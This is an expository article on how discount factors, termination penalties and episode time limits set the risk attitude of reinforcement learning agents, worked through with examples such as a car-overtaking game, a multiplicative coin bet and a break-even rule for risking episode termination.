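# How discount factors, termination penalties and episode horizons set a learned agent's risk attitude

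## What the agent maximises and what its risk attitude is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over thousands or millions of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers train game players, simulated racing drivers and robots this way. They specify the reward with some care, but seldom specify how much risk the agent should take to earn it. Three settings that they choose for other reasons determine this: how steeply they discount later reward, how heavily they penalise an attempt that ends in failure, and how long they let an attempt last.

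### The terms, in one small game

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) describe a game called Queue of Cars, which has nearly all the elements needed to show how an agent's objective sets its risk attitude. The agent drives a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one slot and no risk of a collision, or overtake, which has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward and a 10 per cent chance of hitting oncoming traffic. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards or penalties.

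An episode is one play of the game. Termination is when something that happens in the episode ends it, here a crash or the exit. A time limit ends the episode after a fixed number of steps. When the agent crashes in this game, it loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards. A designer who wanted more caution could add a termination penalty, which is a negative reward for crashing. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, such as "never overtake" or "overtake only in the last two slots".

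The return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The agent counts the next reward in full and multiplies each later reward by γ for every further step of delay. As a rule of thumb, rewards count for little beyond about 1/(1−γ) steps, the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 5 for γ = 0.8. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the two traditional set-ups as a fixed γ below 1 for continuing tasks and γ = 1, meaning no discounting, for episodic tasks. Pitis adds that nobody had shown that fixed discounting suits general-purpose use.

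### Neutral about return, not about crashes

A single policy can produce different returns in different episodes by chance. In *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) treat the return as a random variable and call the standard goal of maximising its mean the "risk-neutral objective". The spread of returns does not affect this objective, so a policy that always returns 1 scores the same as one that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability.

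An agent's risk attitude is how much expected gain it gives up to avoid uncertainty about a stated outcome, or requires to accept that uncertainty. Most of the confusion about risk attitude comes from leaving the outcome unstated. If the outcome is money or score, we can test the attitude by offering the agent a choice between a gamble and a sure amount equal to the gamble's mean. A risk-averse agent takes the sure amount, even if it is slightly less than the mean. A risk-loving agent takes the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. If the outcome is survival, there is no sure middle value to offer, so we measure how much extra expected reward the agent requires for each additional percentage point of risk of death.

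Standard training maximises expected return, an objective that is risk-neutral in return. The same agent can have almost any attitude to risk in survival, score, money or arrival time, depending on how the reward and the discounting turn those outcomes into return.

Queue of Cars shows how much an agent's attitude to return can differ from its attitude to crashing. Without a time limit, a driver who never overtakes always reaches the exit, after 18 steps on average. A driver who always overtakes gains each slot safely with probability 8/9, so it survives all nine with probability (8/9)⁹, about 35 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.84 for never overtaking and 0.32 for always overtaking. With γ = 0.8, always overtaking is better, at 0.048 against 0.033. An agent that learns well with γ = 0.8 will therefore accept a 65 per cent chance of a crash, although it is exactly as neutral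 about return as the careful driver. The designer changed only the agent's preference about time, but making it more impatient also made it more willing to crash.

### A bet that most players lose

Bets with money are a cleaner test because the reward can be the thing people care about. Suppose a player bets their whole wealth on repeated tosses of a fair coin, and each toss multiplies that wealth by 1.5 on heads or 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per toss, so after 100 tosses expected wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting wealth.

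The median player gets 50 heads and 50 tails. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so this player ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the stake, a loss of 99.5 per cent. Finishing ahead takes at least 56 heads, and about one player in seven gets that many. Half of the factor of 131 comes from sequences with 72 or more heads, which occur about six times in a million.

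*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process like this non-ergodic because the average over many runs at one moment differs from the average along a single endless run. Suppose an agent receives each toss's change in wealth as its reward, with no discounting. Its return is then final wealth minus initial wealth, so an agent that is risk-neutral about return is also risk-neutral about money. Its best policy is to stake everything on every toss, which is reckless for anyone who cares about the chance of finishing ahead.

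A maximiser of expected money bets the same way whether it looks one toss ahead or a thousand, so short-sightedness does not explain why it stakes everything. The discussion in *Meetup notes Ole Peters on ergodicity* includes an argument for this. For any number of tosses remaining, the best future play multiplies the expected value of the player's current wealth by some constant C, and multiplying every option by C does not change which option is largest. The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues makes a related point about average-reward training, which maximises reward per step over an endless run. This training still takes an expectation first, so the agent still stakes everything.

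The same tutorial opens with a delivery robot that, unlike the gambler, becomes cautious when it plans further ahead. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot; a safe route takes 20 steps. On a single trip, the direct route earns about 89 points in expectation and the safe route earns 80. Over 100 planned trips, always going direct earns about 5,650 points in expectation, against 8,000 for always taking the safe route. Maximising plain expected return over enough trips is therefore enough to make the robot cautious, because a destroyed robot makes no later deliveries.

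### What trained agents did with the bet

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to choose what fraction F of its wealth to stake on each toss of the bet. Training lasted 100,000 episodes and used proximal policy optimisation, a popular training algorithm, with its default settings. Over 100 runs of 1,000 tosses, each starting with a wealth of 100, the trained policy ended with a median wealth of 0.00025 and a mean of 115.

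Next they changed the reward from the change in wealth to the change in the logarithm of wealth, and trained again. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883.

The first agent had learned to raise the mean, which was its objective, although its policy usually ended in ruin. When the experimenters ran the policy a million times, the mean was about 48,010. The earlier mean of 115, far below 15,883, came from only a hundred runs, which missed the rare, very large gains.

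The exact solutions are more extreme than the learned ones. Expected wealth after T tosses is (1 + 0.05F)ᵀ times the start, so F = 1 is optimal, though the median after 1,000 tosses would then be around 10⁻²¹. A constant stake of about 69 per cent would give the observed median. Training understandably stopped short of the optimum, because the true mean at full stake is above 10²³ and no practicable number of episodes would reveal it. For log wealth, the expected gain per toss is ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F). This peaks at F = 0.25, the stake given by the Kelly criterion, where wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent per toss. Results varied between training runs, and some of the log-wealth agents got stuck at a stake of zero.

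Neural networks can learn to be more cautious when each training episode repeats a decision. *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) tests networks on a choice between a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that halves it with probability p and otherwise doubles it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action once p passes 53 per cent, while one that maximises long-run growth should switch at 37 per cent. The networks switched near 53 per cent when each training episode held a single decision. When an episode repeated the decision several times, the switching point moved toward 37 per cent, although the reward was unchanged.

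This seems puzzling because, by the argument about the constant C, a perfect maximiser of expected wealth would not have changed its behaviour. Verbruggen and colleagues point to the agent's sample of experience. Over repeated rounds, typical outcomes dominate what the agent sees, and the rare fortunes that raise the mean hardly ever appear. The loss function may also have contributed. The networks learned with a smooth L1 loss, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size rather than their square. With long-tailed returns, this pulls estimates away from the mean and toward the median. The experiment does not separate these causes. Either way, training on a risk-neutral objective can produce a policy that is not risk-neutral.

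### "Just reward log wealth"

Economists answer the puzzle with expected utility theory. As Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) define it in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, a person assigns each amount of money x a subjective value U(x) and picks the gamble with the highest probability-weighted sum of those values. In *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, Collins applies this to a player with 100 dollars and logarithmic utility. The player refuses the toss because its expected utility is 0.5 ln 150 + 0.5 ln 60 = 4.55, while the utility of keeping the money is ln 100 = 4.61.

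In the second experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the agent's rewards are changes in log wealth. These add up to final log wealth minus initial log wealth, so the agent maximises expected final log wealth. It is still risk-neutral with respect to its return, but it is now risk-averse with respect to money.

Researchers have long disagreed about why the logarithm should be the right choice. The physicist Ole Peters and others, under the name "ergodicity economics", derive it from how wealth grows rather than from psychology. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard this as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, answer that their theory makes its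 own predictions and that laboratory experiments have supported them. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares how much an investor should put into a risky asset under growth maximisation and under expected utility. The first gives the asset's excess return divided by its variance. The second, in its most common form, divides this by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion, so the two agree only when the coefficient is 1, which is the logarithmic case.

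None of this changes what a trained agent does once the reward is chosen, but it does show that using log wealth as the reward is a choice, and one that implies a strong risk attitude. Doctor and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example that starts with 10,000 dollars and lasts three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, for certain, and leaves less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). More than 99.9 per cent of the time, B ends with ten million dollars. A still has the higher average growth rate, so an agent whose reward is log wealth would choose A.

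The logarithm also fits only some bets. Collins simulated a version with fixed sums, plus 50 or minus 40 dollars per toss, for 10,000 players who each started with 100 dollars. After 100 tosses the median player had 600 dollars, although 5,439 players had fallen below zero at some point. A log-wealth agent refuses this game because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Refusing may be wise if falling below zero means bankruptcy, but if the player can borrow to keep playing, the agent is turning down a very good game. The designer therefore has to know how wealth changes and what counts as ruin before writing the reward. Baumann and colleagues tried to reduce how much the designer must know by estimating a suitable transformation from a recorded run of the coin bet. Agents trained on it reached a median of 17,517, higher than agents trained on the hand-picked logarithm.

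### Choosing a risk measure on purpose

Rewarding log wealth changes the return but keeps its mean as the target. Risk-sensitive training usually keeps the return and optimises something other than its mean, with a degree of caution that the designer sets explicitly. One such measure is conditional value at risk, which at the 10 per cent level is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. In Queue of Cars with γ = 0.8, the worst tenth for a driver who always overtakes are all crashes, with a return of zero. For a driver who never overtakes, they are late arrivals, with a tiny but positive return. Conditional value at risk therefore favours never overtaking, whereas the mean favoured always overtaking.

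Petrik and Ghavamzadeh also describe criteria that subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean return, or take the expectation of an exponential function of the return. They list how to construct criteria that are both meaningful and tractable as an open question. For instance, standard methods rely on improving a policy step by step, which doesn't work for variance because a policy with lower variance from every later state can still have higher variance from the current one.

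An explicit measure doesn't guarantee a sensible attitude either. Baumann and colleagues tried the exponential measure on the coin bet. The risk-loving setting ran into numerical overflow, and the risk-averse settings consistently produced agents that staked nothing. A short calculation suggests why. If the exponent's coefficient is β < 0, the best stake on a toss is about 0.25/|β| regardless of the player's wealth, so it becomes a negligible fraction of that wealth as the wealth grows. An agent with this measure never goes broke on the bet but hardly profits from it.

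## When it pays to risk ending the episode

At every step, an agent trained on plain expected return weighs a reward it could take now against all the rewards it would get later. In a simple case, this comparison can be written in one line of algebra, and the discount factor, the termination penalty and the time limit all affect it through the same bracketed term.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. A safe action earns r and the episode continues. A risky action earns r + g, but with probability p it also ends the episode and costs the agent a penalty D. Let V be the continuation value, meaning the return the agent can expect from the next step onward if the episode goes on. Seen from the present step, V counts for γV. The two actions are worth:

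safe: r + γV

risky: r + g − pD + (1 − p)γV

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the risky action is better if and only if

g > p × (D + γV)

The bracketed term is what the agent loses when the episode ends, which is the penalty D plus the discounted future reward γV. Losing a point of discounted future reward deters the agent exactly as much as a point of penalty. A designer can change D directly. Raising γ gives V more weight and, if rewards are positive, also increases V itself. A time limit caps V, which falls to zero at the last step.

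Some roboticists use lost future reward as the only penalty. In *CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, a robot that breaks a limit loses all its future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, although the simulation continues. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, apply the method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. In their statement of the break-even rule, the best policy will generally keep breaking a soft limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from early termination.

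Breaking a limit ends the episode with a probability of at most 25 per cent for soft limits, such as joint speed, and 100 per cent for hard ones, such as falling over. It also reduces the reward for the current step by the same percentage. At 25 per cent, a violation is therefore worthwhile if it adds more than a third of the total reward the robot would otherwise receive from that step on. The trained policy broke no hard limits, and it violated soft limits for as little as a tenth of the time that a policy trained without constraints did.

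### One gamble at three discount factors

Suppose the safe action earns r = 1, and the risky action earns g = 5 more but has a p = 0.05 chance of ending the episode. The agent takes the risk whenever termination would reduce its return by less than g/p = 100. With no termination penalty and no time limit, the value of always playing safe is V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, V is 10 and the expected loss from one gamble is 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, far less than the gain of 5. With γ = 0.99, the expected loss is 4.95, so the gamble is barely worth taking. With γ = 0.999, it is 49.95, and the agent should refuse. The best policy switches from gambling to refusing where γ/(1 − γ) = 100, which is at γ = 100/101, or about 0.9901.

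This calculation assumes that the agent plays safe after the gamble, but an agent that prefers the gamble would keep gambling. Its continuation value is then 6/(1 − 0.95γ), the return from gambling at every step, instead of 1/(1 − γ). The two values are equal at γ = 100/101, where both are 101, so the agent's preference still switches at the same discount factor.

Near the break-even discount factor, policies with nearly equal returns can behave very differently. At γ = 0.99, gambling at every step returns 100.8 and playing safe returns 100, but an agent that always gambles lasts 20 steps on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100. At γ = 0.991, the best policy never gambles.

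The gambler's formula multiplies γ by the 95 per cent chance of survival, which has the same effect as using a lower γ. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, interprets the discount factor itself as a chance of survival, so γ = 0.9 could represent a 10 per cent chance of not reaching the next step. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses the same equivalence in a learning algorithm, treating the chance of not being terminated as a discount factor that changes with the situation.

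Unavoidable danger makes an agent less careful about avoidable danger. If an agent with γ = 1 faces an added 1 per cent chance per step that the episode ends whatever it does, it makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.99 in a world without this hazard. It takes more risks because its future is worth less, so it loses less if the episode ends.

### Working backward from the last step

If an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, an agent can do without discounting (γ = 1) because the fixed length keeps the return finite, as Pardo and colleagues point out. The best policy then depends on how many steps remain. The standard way to find it is backward induction, which solves the last step, uses its value to solve the step before, and continues back to the first step.

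Start with D = 0. At the last step the agent has no future reward to lose, so it gambles for 6 points instead of taking 1. With two steps left, a failure would cost it the 6 points it expects from the last step. The expected loss is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 against a gain of 5, so it gambles again, and its expected return over the two steps is 6 + 0.95 × 6 = 11.7. As long as gambling remains the better choice, the expected return with n steps left is

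Vₙ = 120 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The agent plays safe whenever it has more than 100 points to lose. With 36 steps left, the 35 after the current one are worth 100.1 points, so it plays safe. One step later, the remaining 34 are worth 99.0 points, so it gambles. It has even more to lose earlier in the episode, so in a 1,000-step episode it plays safe for the first 965 steps and gambles for the last 35.

The value of continuing the episode includes the gambles the agent will take later. Because it will gamble in the last 35 steps, it expects about 100 points from them, rather than the 35 it would earn by playing safe at 1 point per step. With more than 35 steps left, its future is worth more than about 100 points, which is too much to risk. An estimate that assumes safe play for the rest of the episode wouldn't reach 100 points until 100 steps remained, so it would have the agent start gambling too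 early.

A penalty lowers both the immediate gain from gambling and the expected return from the remaining steps. With D = 50, each gamble carries an expected penalty of 2.5 points, and the agent gambles only while the remaining steps are worth less than 50. The expected return from n steps is now 70 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which passes 50 at 25 steps, so the agent gambles in the last 25. With D = 100, the expected penalty of 5 cancels the gain even at the last step, so the agent has no reason to gamble.

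| Penalty D | Steps of gambling at the end | Chance of failing before the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 83% |
| 50 | 25 | 72% |
| 90 | 8 | 34% |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0% |

A penalty of half the required size removes little of the risk. Making each gamble safer doesn't help much either. The agent's chance of getting through the gambling phase is roughly r/(r + g − pD), which is 1/6 for any p when D = 0. If each gamble were ten times safer, with p = 0.005, the agent would start gambling 358 steps before the end instead of 35, and would still fail about five times in six.

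Pardo and colleagues note that designers commonly keep γ below 1 even when episodes have a fixed length. The discount and the episode length then jointly determine when the agent gambles. With D = 0 and γ = 0.99, the agent in this example gambles from the first step, however long the episode is. With γ = 0.999, it gambles only in the last 37 steps.

### When every step costs something

Continuing has had positive value so far, but designers often give a small negative reward at each step so that the agent finishes quickly. Suppose r = −1 and γ = 0.99, with no time limit. The value of continuing is then −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, or −99 after discounting by one step. With a termination penalty of D, the agent loses D − 99 by ending the episode. If D is below 99, this loss is negative, so ending the episode is a gain and the agent will give up reward to bring it about. The agent prefers to continue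 only if D is above 99.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises return, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some alternative has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

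Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length, because it changes every policy's return equally. When the agent can end the episode, policies that keep it going longer collect that constant more times. Shifting rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, which the designer may not expect. Continuing to give the agent −1 per step after termination would remove the distortion. With γ = 0.99, those rewards have a discounted sum of −99, which is where the break-even penalty comes from.

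Under a time limit, an agent has the most incentive to risk termination at the end of an episode if rewards are positive, and at the start if they are negative. For example, with a reward of r = −1 per step, no discounting (γ = 1) and a termination penalty of D = 50, the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode whenever more than 50 steps remain. If it can end a 200-step episode at will, it does so immediately.

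Smaller step costs don't make failure attractive, but they still change how much risk an agent accepts. Gao works through a robot on a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move has a 20 per cent chance of going sideways. Only the reward for entering the other squares varies:

- Below −1.6284 per step, the robot heads for the nearest exit from most squares, even if that exit is worth −1.
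- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the other.
- Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no risk at all.
- Above 0, it never leaves.

In the square beside the bad exit, moving toward the good exit carries a 10 per cent risk of slipping into the bad one. The robot can avoid this risk by pushing against the wall on the other side until it happens to slide away, which takes five steps on average. At a reward of −0.04 per step, the penalty for those steps outweighs the benefit of avoiding the risk, so the robot moves toward the good exit. When the reward per step is above −0.0221, it pushes against the wall instead.

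The sign reversal occurs in ordinary control tasks. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a controller meant to hold a simulated pendulum upright, penalized for leaning and effort. When they ended episodes in which the pendulum leaned too far, a new local optimum appeared, at which the controller tipped the pendulum over to stop the penalties. Adding a penalty for termination or a bonus for each step before it mitigated the problem. They suggest using positive rewards by default, which avoids having to tune the termination penalty or the bonus.

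Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues find a related problem when *CaT*'s method is used with negative reward terms. Suppose a robot loses points for using power. Breaking a limit scales down the reward for that step, including the power penalty, so the robot loses fewer points for using power while it is breaking a limit. Breaking a hard limit removes the power penalty entirely. They reward low power use instead, so that a violation can only reduce the robot's return.

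The reversal also affects agents whose designers did not choose the reward by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common reward formula gives only positive rewards and another gives only negative ones, while both implicitly give zero after the episode ends.

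In their example, an expert takes two moves to reach a goal. An agent can copy the first move, go back, and copy it again before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and the positive formula, the direct route yields a higher return only if the first move's reward is less than about 2 per cent of the final move's. A fully trained discriminator would put it at about 63 per cent, so looping yields more. With those rewards, γ would have to fall below about 0.73 before the agent copied the expert faithfully.

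*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the effect in trained agents. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit and the agents failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In tasks with several ways to end an episode, such as GoToDoor, agents with negative rewards ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

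Such a bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is, if the task happens to reward what the bias encourages. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore provides two tiny test tasks with identical moves, one with a reward of +1 at every step and the other with −1. An algorithm biased toward long or short episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

### How far the rule carries over

The derivation assumes the agent knows the probabilities, faces a single repeated situation and optimises perfectly. A trained agent meets none of these conditions exactly.

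Errors in p matter as much as errors in the cost of termination, because the rule multiplies the two. In the worked example, D = 100 is just enough to prevent gambling. If the agent estimates p at 0.04 instead of 0.05, the required penalty rises to 125. A penalty set at break-even therefore fails to prevent gambling if the agent underestimates p even slightly.

In most tasks V varies from one situation to the next. The rule still applies to each choice if both actions lead to the same future when the agent survives, but the same penalty makes the agent cautious when its prospects are good and willing to gamble when they are poor, because it then has little to lose. If failure comes several steps after the choice that made it inevitable, the agent discounts the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derive sufficient penalties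 for such cases, and these penalties grow exponentially with the delay.

A higher γ can favour either caution or risk, depending on when the gains and losses arrive. In the worked example, the risky action brings an immediate reward and a later loss, so a higher γ favours caution. Suppose instead that a risky action loses the agent 5 points now and has a 5 per cent chance of ending the episode, but otherwise permanently doubles its reward from 1 to 2 points per step. This risk is worth taking only if γ is above about 0.85, so here a higher γ favours risk.

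The effect of the termination penalty D is more robust, because it holds however complicated the task is. A policy's expected return equals its expected return from other rewards minus D times its expected number of penalised endings, with later endings discounted. Raising D lowers the return most for policies with the highest discounted number of these endings, so it cannot make the optimal policy one that has more of them.

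The rule also assumes that termination is worth zero apart from D. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed this assumption in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained game-playing agents to seek out events that the agents predicted badly, and hid the end-of-episode signal from them. Death therefore only moved an agent back to the start of the game, and the agent lost only the difference in expected future reward between the place where it died and the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

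An agent can follow a policy found by backward induction only if it knows how many steps remain. In a 100-step version of the example with D = 0, an agent with a clock plays safe for 65 steps and then gambles, for an expected return of 165. An agent without a clock that must take the same action at every step gambles throughout, because gambling returns 119 and playing safe returns 100. It could raise its return to about 130 by choosing at random at each step, with the best probability of gambling. Because the agent with a clock gambles only in the last 35 steps, it has a 17 per cent chance of surviving the episode, compared with 0.6 per cent for the agent that always gambles.

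Imperfect optimisation matters most near the discount factors at which the better policy changes. At γ = 0.99, a learning algorithm would have to detect a difference in return of less than 1 per cent to find the better policy. At γ = 0.999, playing safe returns 1,000 and gambling returns 118, so even a crude learner could easily detect the difference if it tried both.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large model whose behaviour changed with its break-even point. They trained an image generator to inspect its own picture and then either edit it or declare it done. The model lost 0.5 points for declaring a wrong picture done and earned no bonus for stopping on a correct one, so stopping broke even only when it was completely confident that the picture was correct. In a second version, they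 rewarded stopping on a correct picture and penalised editing one, which lowered the break-even confidence to 50 per cent.

The second model stopped too early. It declared 112 wrong pictures done, which accounted for all but four of its final failures, and its accuracy was 79 per cent, against 82 per cent for the first model. Each version was trained only once, so the three-point gap could partly be chance. The failures are still consistent with the lower break-even point, since the model stopped working on pictures that it could have repaired.

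## The discount factor

Under the break-even rule, a higher γ makes a gamble less attractive when the reward comes at once and the harm comes later, but it can make a gamble more attractive when the harm comes first. Some gambles remain attractive at any γ below 1.

### Discounting as a constant chance of ending

Gao's interpretation of the discount factor as a chance of survival is exact for expected returns. If an episode lasts at least t more steps with probability γᵗ, an undiscounted reward t steps away contributes γᵗ times its size on average, just as it would for an agent that discounts by γ with no risk of termination. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an equality that holds for every policy, state and action.

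The equality holds only for averages. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return in the safe world is 100 every time. In the hazardous world the undiscounted return also averages 100, but its standard deviation is about 99.5, because some episodes end almost immediately and others run for hundreds of steps. An agent that maximised conditional value at risk would treat these two worlds very differently. The ending implied by γ also carries no penalty beyond the loss of future reward, whereas a designer may attach a large penalty to real crashes.

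Fedus and colleagues object that this interpretation assumes a constant hazard that the agent knows exactly. Following a 1998 argument by Sozou, they suppose that each episode has its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1 + kt), which is known as hyperbolic discounting. It falls more slowly than an exponential because each step survived is evidence that the episode's hazard rate is low. If the agent survives t steps, the expected hazard drops from k to k/(1 + kt).

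The difference is large at long delays. With a known hazard of 1 per cent per step, the chance of lasting 500 steps is about 0.7 per cent, but it is about 17 per cent if 1 per cent is only the average of an uncertain hazard. An agent that mistakes the average for a known rate therefore gives consequences 500 steps away about a twenty-fifth of the correct weight.

Fedus and colleagues built a small task, Pathworld, to test this. The agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, and the hidden hazard averages 0.05 per step. Discounting at the average hazard, with γ ≈ 0.951, ranks path 3 highest, but its expected value is 2.07, compared with 2.22 for paths 4 and 5. A fixed γ of 0.975 selects the best path but misvalues the others, so an agent using it could choose badly if the best path were closed.

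The benefit was harder to find in larger tasks. On 19 Atari games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14. A control agent that learned values for many discount factors, but acted using ordinary exponential discounting, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time horizons at once, and is weak evidence for hyperbolic discounting itself.

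More fundamentally, the hazard interpretation applies only to hazards the agent can't influence, such as power cuts, whereas a driving agent causes most of its own crashes. Engineers also commonly lower γ to keep learning stable, which makes the agent behave as if it faced a danger that nobody has measured and that may not exist.

### Late harm and late benefit

At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe 500 steps away counts for 0.66 per cent of its size. A certain loss of 100 points at that distance is discounted to 0.66 points, so the agent will accept it in exchange for one point now. At γ = 0.999, the same loss is discounted to 60.6 points and the agent refuses the trade. The agent's choice changes at γ ≈ 0.9908. To keep γ = 0.99 and still give the loss its full weight, a designer would have to multiply it by 152.

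These delays are counted in steps, and a step can last any length of time. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, 500 steps is ten seconds. If an engineer doubles the decision rate and leaves γ at 0.99, the same ten seconds becomes 1,000 steps, and a loss at the end of it counts for 0.004 per cent of its undiscounted value. γ would have to increase to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, to keep the original weight.

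Discounting shrinks late benefits in the same way, so a low γ also makes an agent turn down gambles on late gains. Suppose it can give up 1 point now for a 50 per cent chance of 10 points in 50 steps. The gamble is worth 5γ⁵⁰ − 1, which is +2.03 at γ = 0.99 and −0.62 at γ = 0.95. With the signs reversed, the agent gains 1 point now and has a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 points in 50 steps, which is worth −2.03 at γ = 0.99 and +0.62 at γ = 0.95. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 therefore makes the agent reject the gamble on a late gain and accept the gamble on a late loss, although the uncertainty is the same in both.

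The agent with γ = 0.95 gives less weight to anything that happens late, so it would be misleading to call it either more or less risk-averse. Many precautions sacrifice reward now for a benefit later. A robot that slows down to inspect a worn joint gives up reward immediately, while the breakdown it avoids may be thousands of steps away. A low γ discourages the inspection for the same reason that it discourages a promising investment.

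For both of these gambles, the decision changes only when γ crosses about 0.968. Similarly, for any task with finitely many situations and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, and within each interval the same policy stays optimal. This is because such a task has finitely many fixed policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The expected return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points.

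In Queue of Cars without a time limit, the optimal policy changes at only one value of γ, 6/7 (about 0.857). The best driver always overtakes below this value and never overtakes above it. Raising γ from 0.86 to 0.999 therefore doesn't change the optimal driver's behaviour, but lowering it from 0.86 to 0.85 raises the chance of a crash from zero to 65 per cent. An engineer who sees identical behaviour at three values of γ can't assume that the next value is safe. In some tasks, the optimal policy doesn't depend on γ at all. Fedus and colleagues point out that if one path is best in both the short and the long term, every way of discounting leads to it.

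### Gambling on the date

So far the uncertainty has been about whether a reward or a loss arrives. In a time lottery, the agent is certain to get the prize but doesn't know when. Suppose one option delivers a prize of 1 in exactly 10 steps, and another delivers the same prize in either 2 or 18 steps with equal probability. The average delay is 10 steps for both options.

At γ = 0.9, the fixed date is worth 0.349 and the lottery 0.480. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.904 and 0.907. The agent prefers the lottery in both cases, but only slightly at γ = 0.99. The lottery is worth as much as a certain delay of about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 9.7 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the agent would therefore accept an average delay about three steps longer if the delay were uncertain.

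The algebra is short. Let x = γ⁸. The lottery is worth

½(γ² + γ¹⁸) = γ¹⁰ × ½(1/x + x)

and ½(1/x + x) exceeds 1 by (1 − x)²/(2x), which is positive whenever γ is between 0 and 1. More generally, γᵗ is a convex function of t, meaning that its curve bends upward. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so E[γᵀ] ≥ γ^E[T] for any uncertain date T. The inequality is strict if the date really is uncertain. Arriving eight steps early gains the agent more than arriving eight steps late loses it.

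For a fixed loss, the preference reverses, and the agent prefers certain timing. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 in exactly 10 steps has a discounted value of −0.349, while an even chance of that loss in 2 or 18 steps has an expected discounted value of −0.480. A survival bonus also makes the agent prefer certain timing. With a bonus of 1 per step at the same γ, surviving exactly 10 steps is worth 6.51, while an even chance of surviving 2 or 18 steps is worth 5.20.

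A designer can make an agent risk-neutral about arrival times by giving it a penalty of 1 point per step without discounting, because the return then falls linearly with delay. The same penalty doesn't work with discounting. At γ = 0.9 the total penalty is 6.51 for the certain arrival and 5.20 for the lottery, so the agent still prefers the lottery. With γ = 1 and a prize but no step penalty, the agent is indifferent to delay altogether, which causes other problems.

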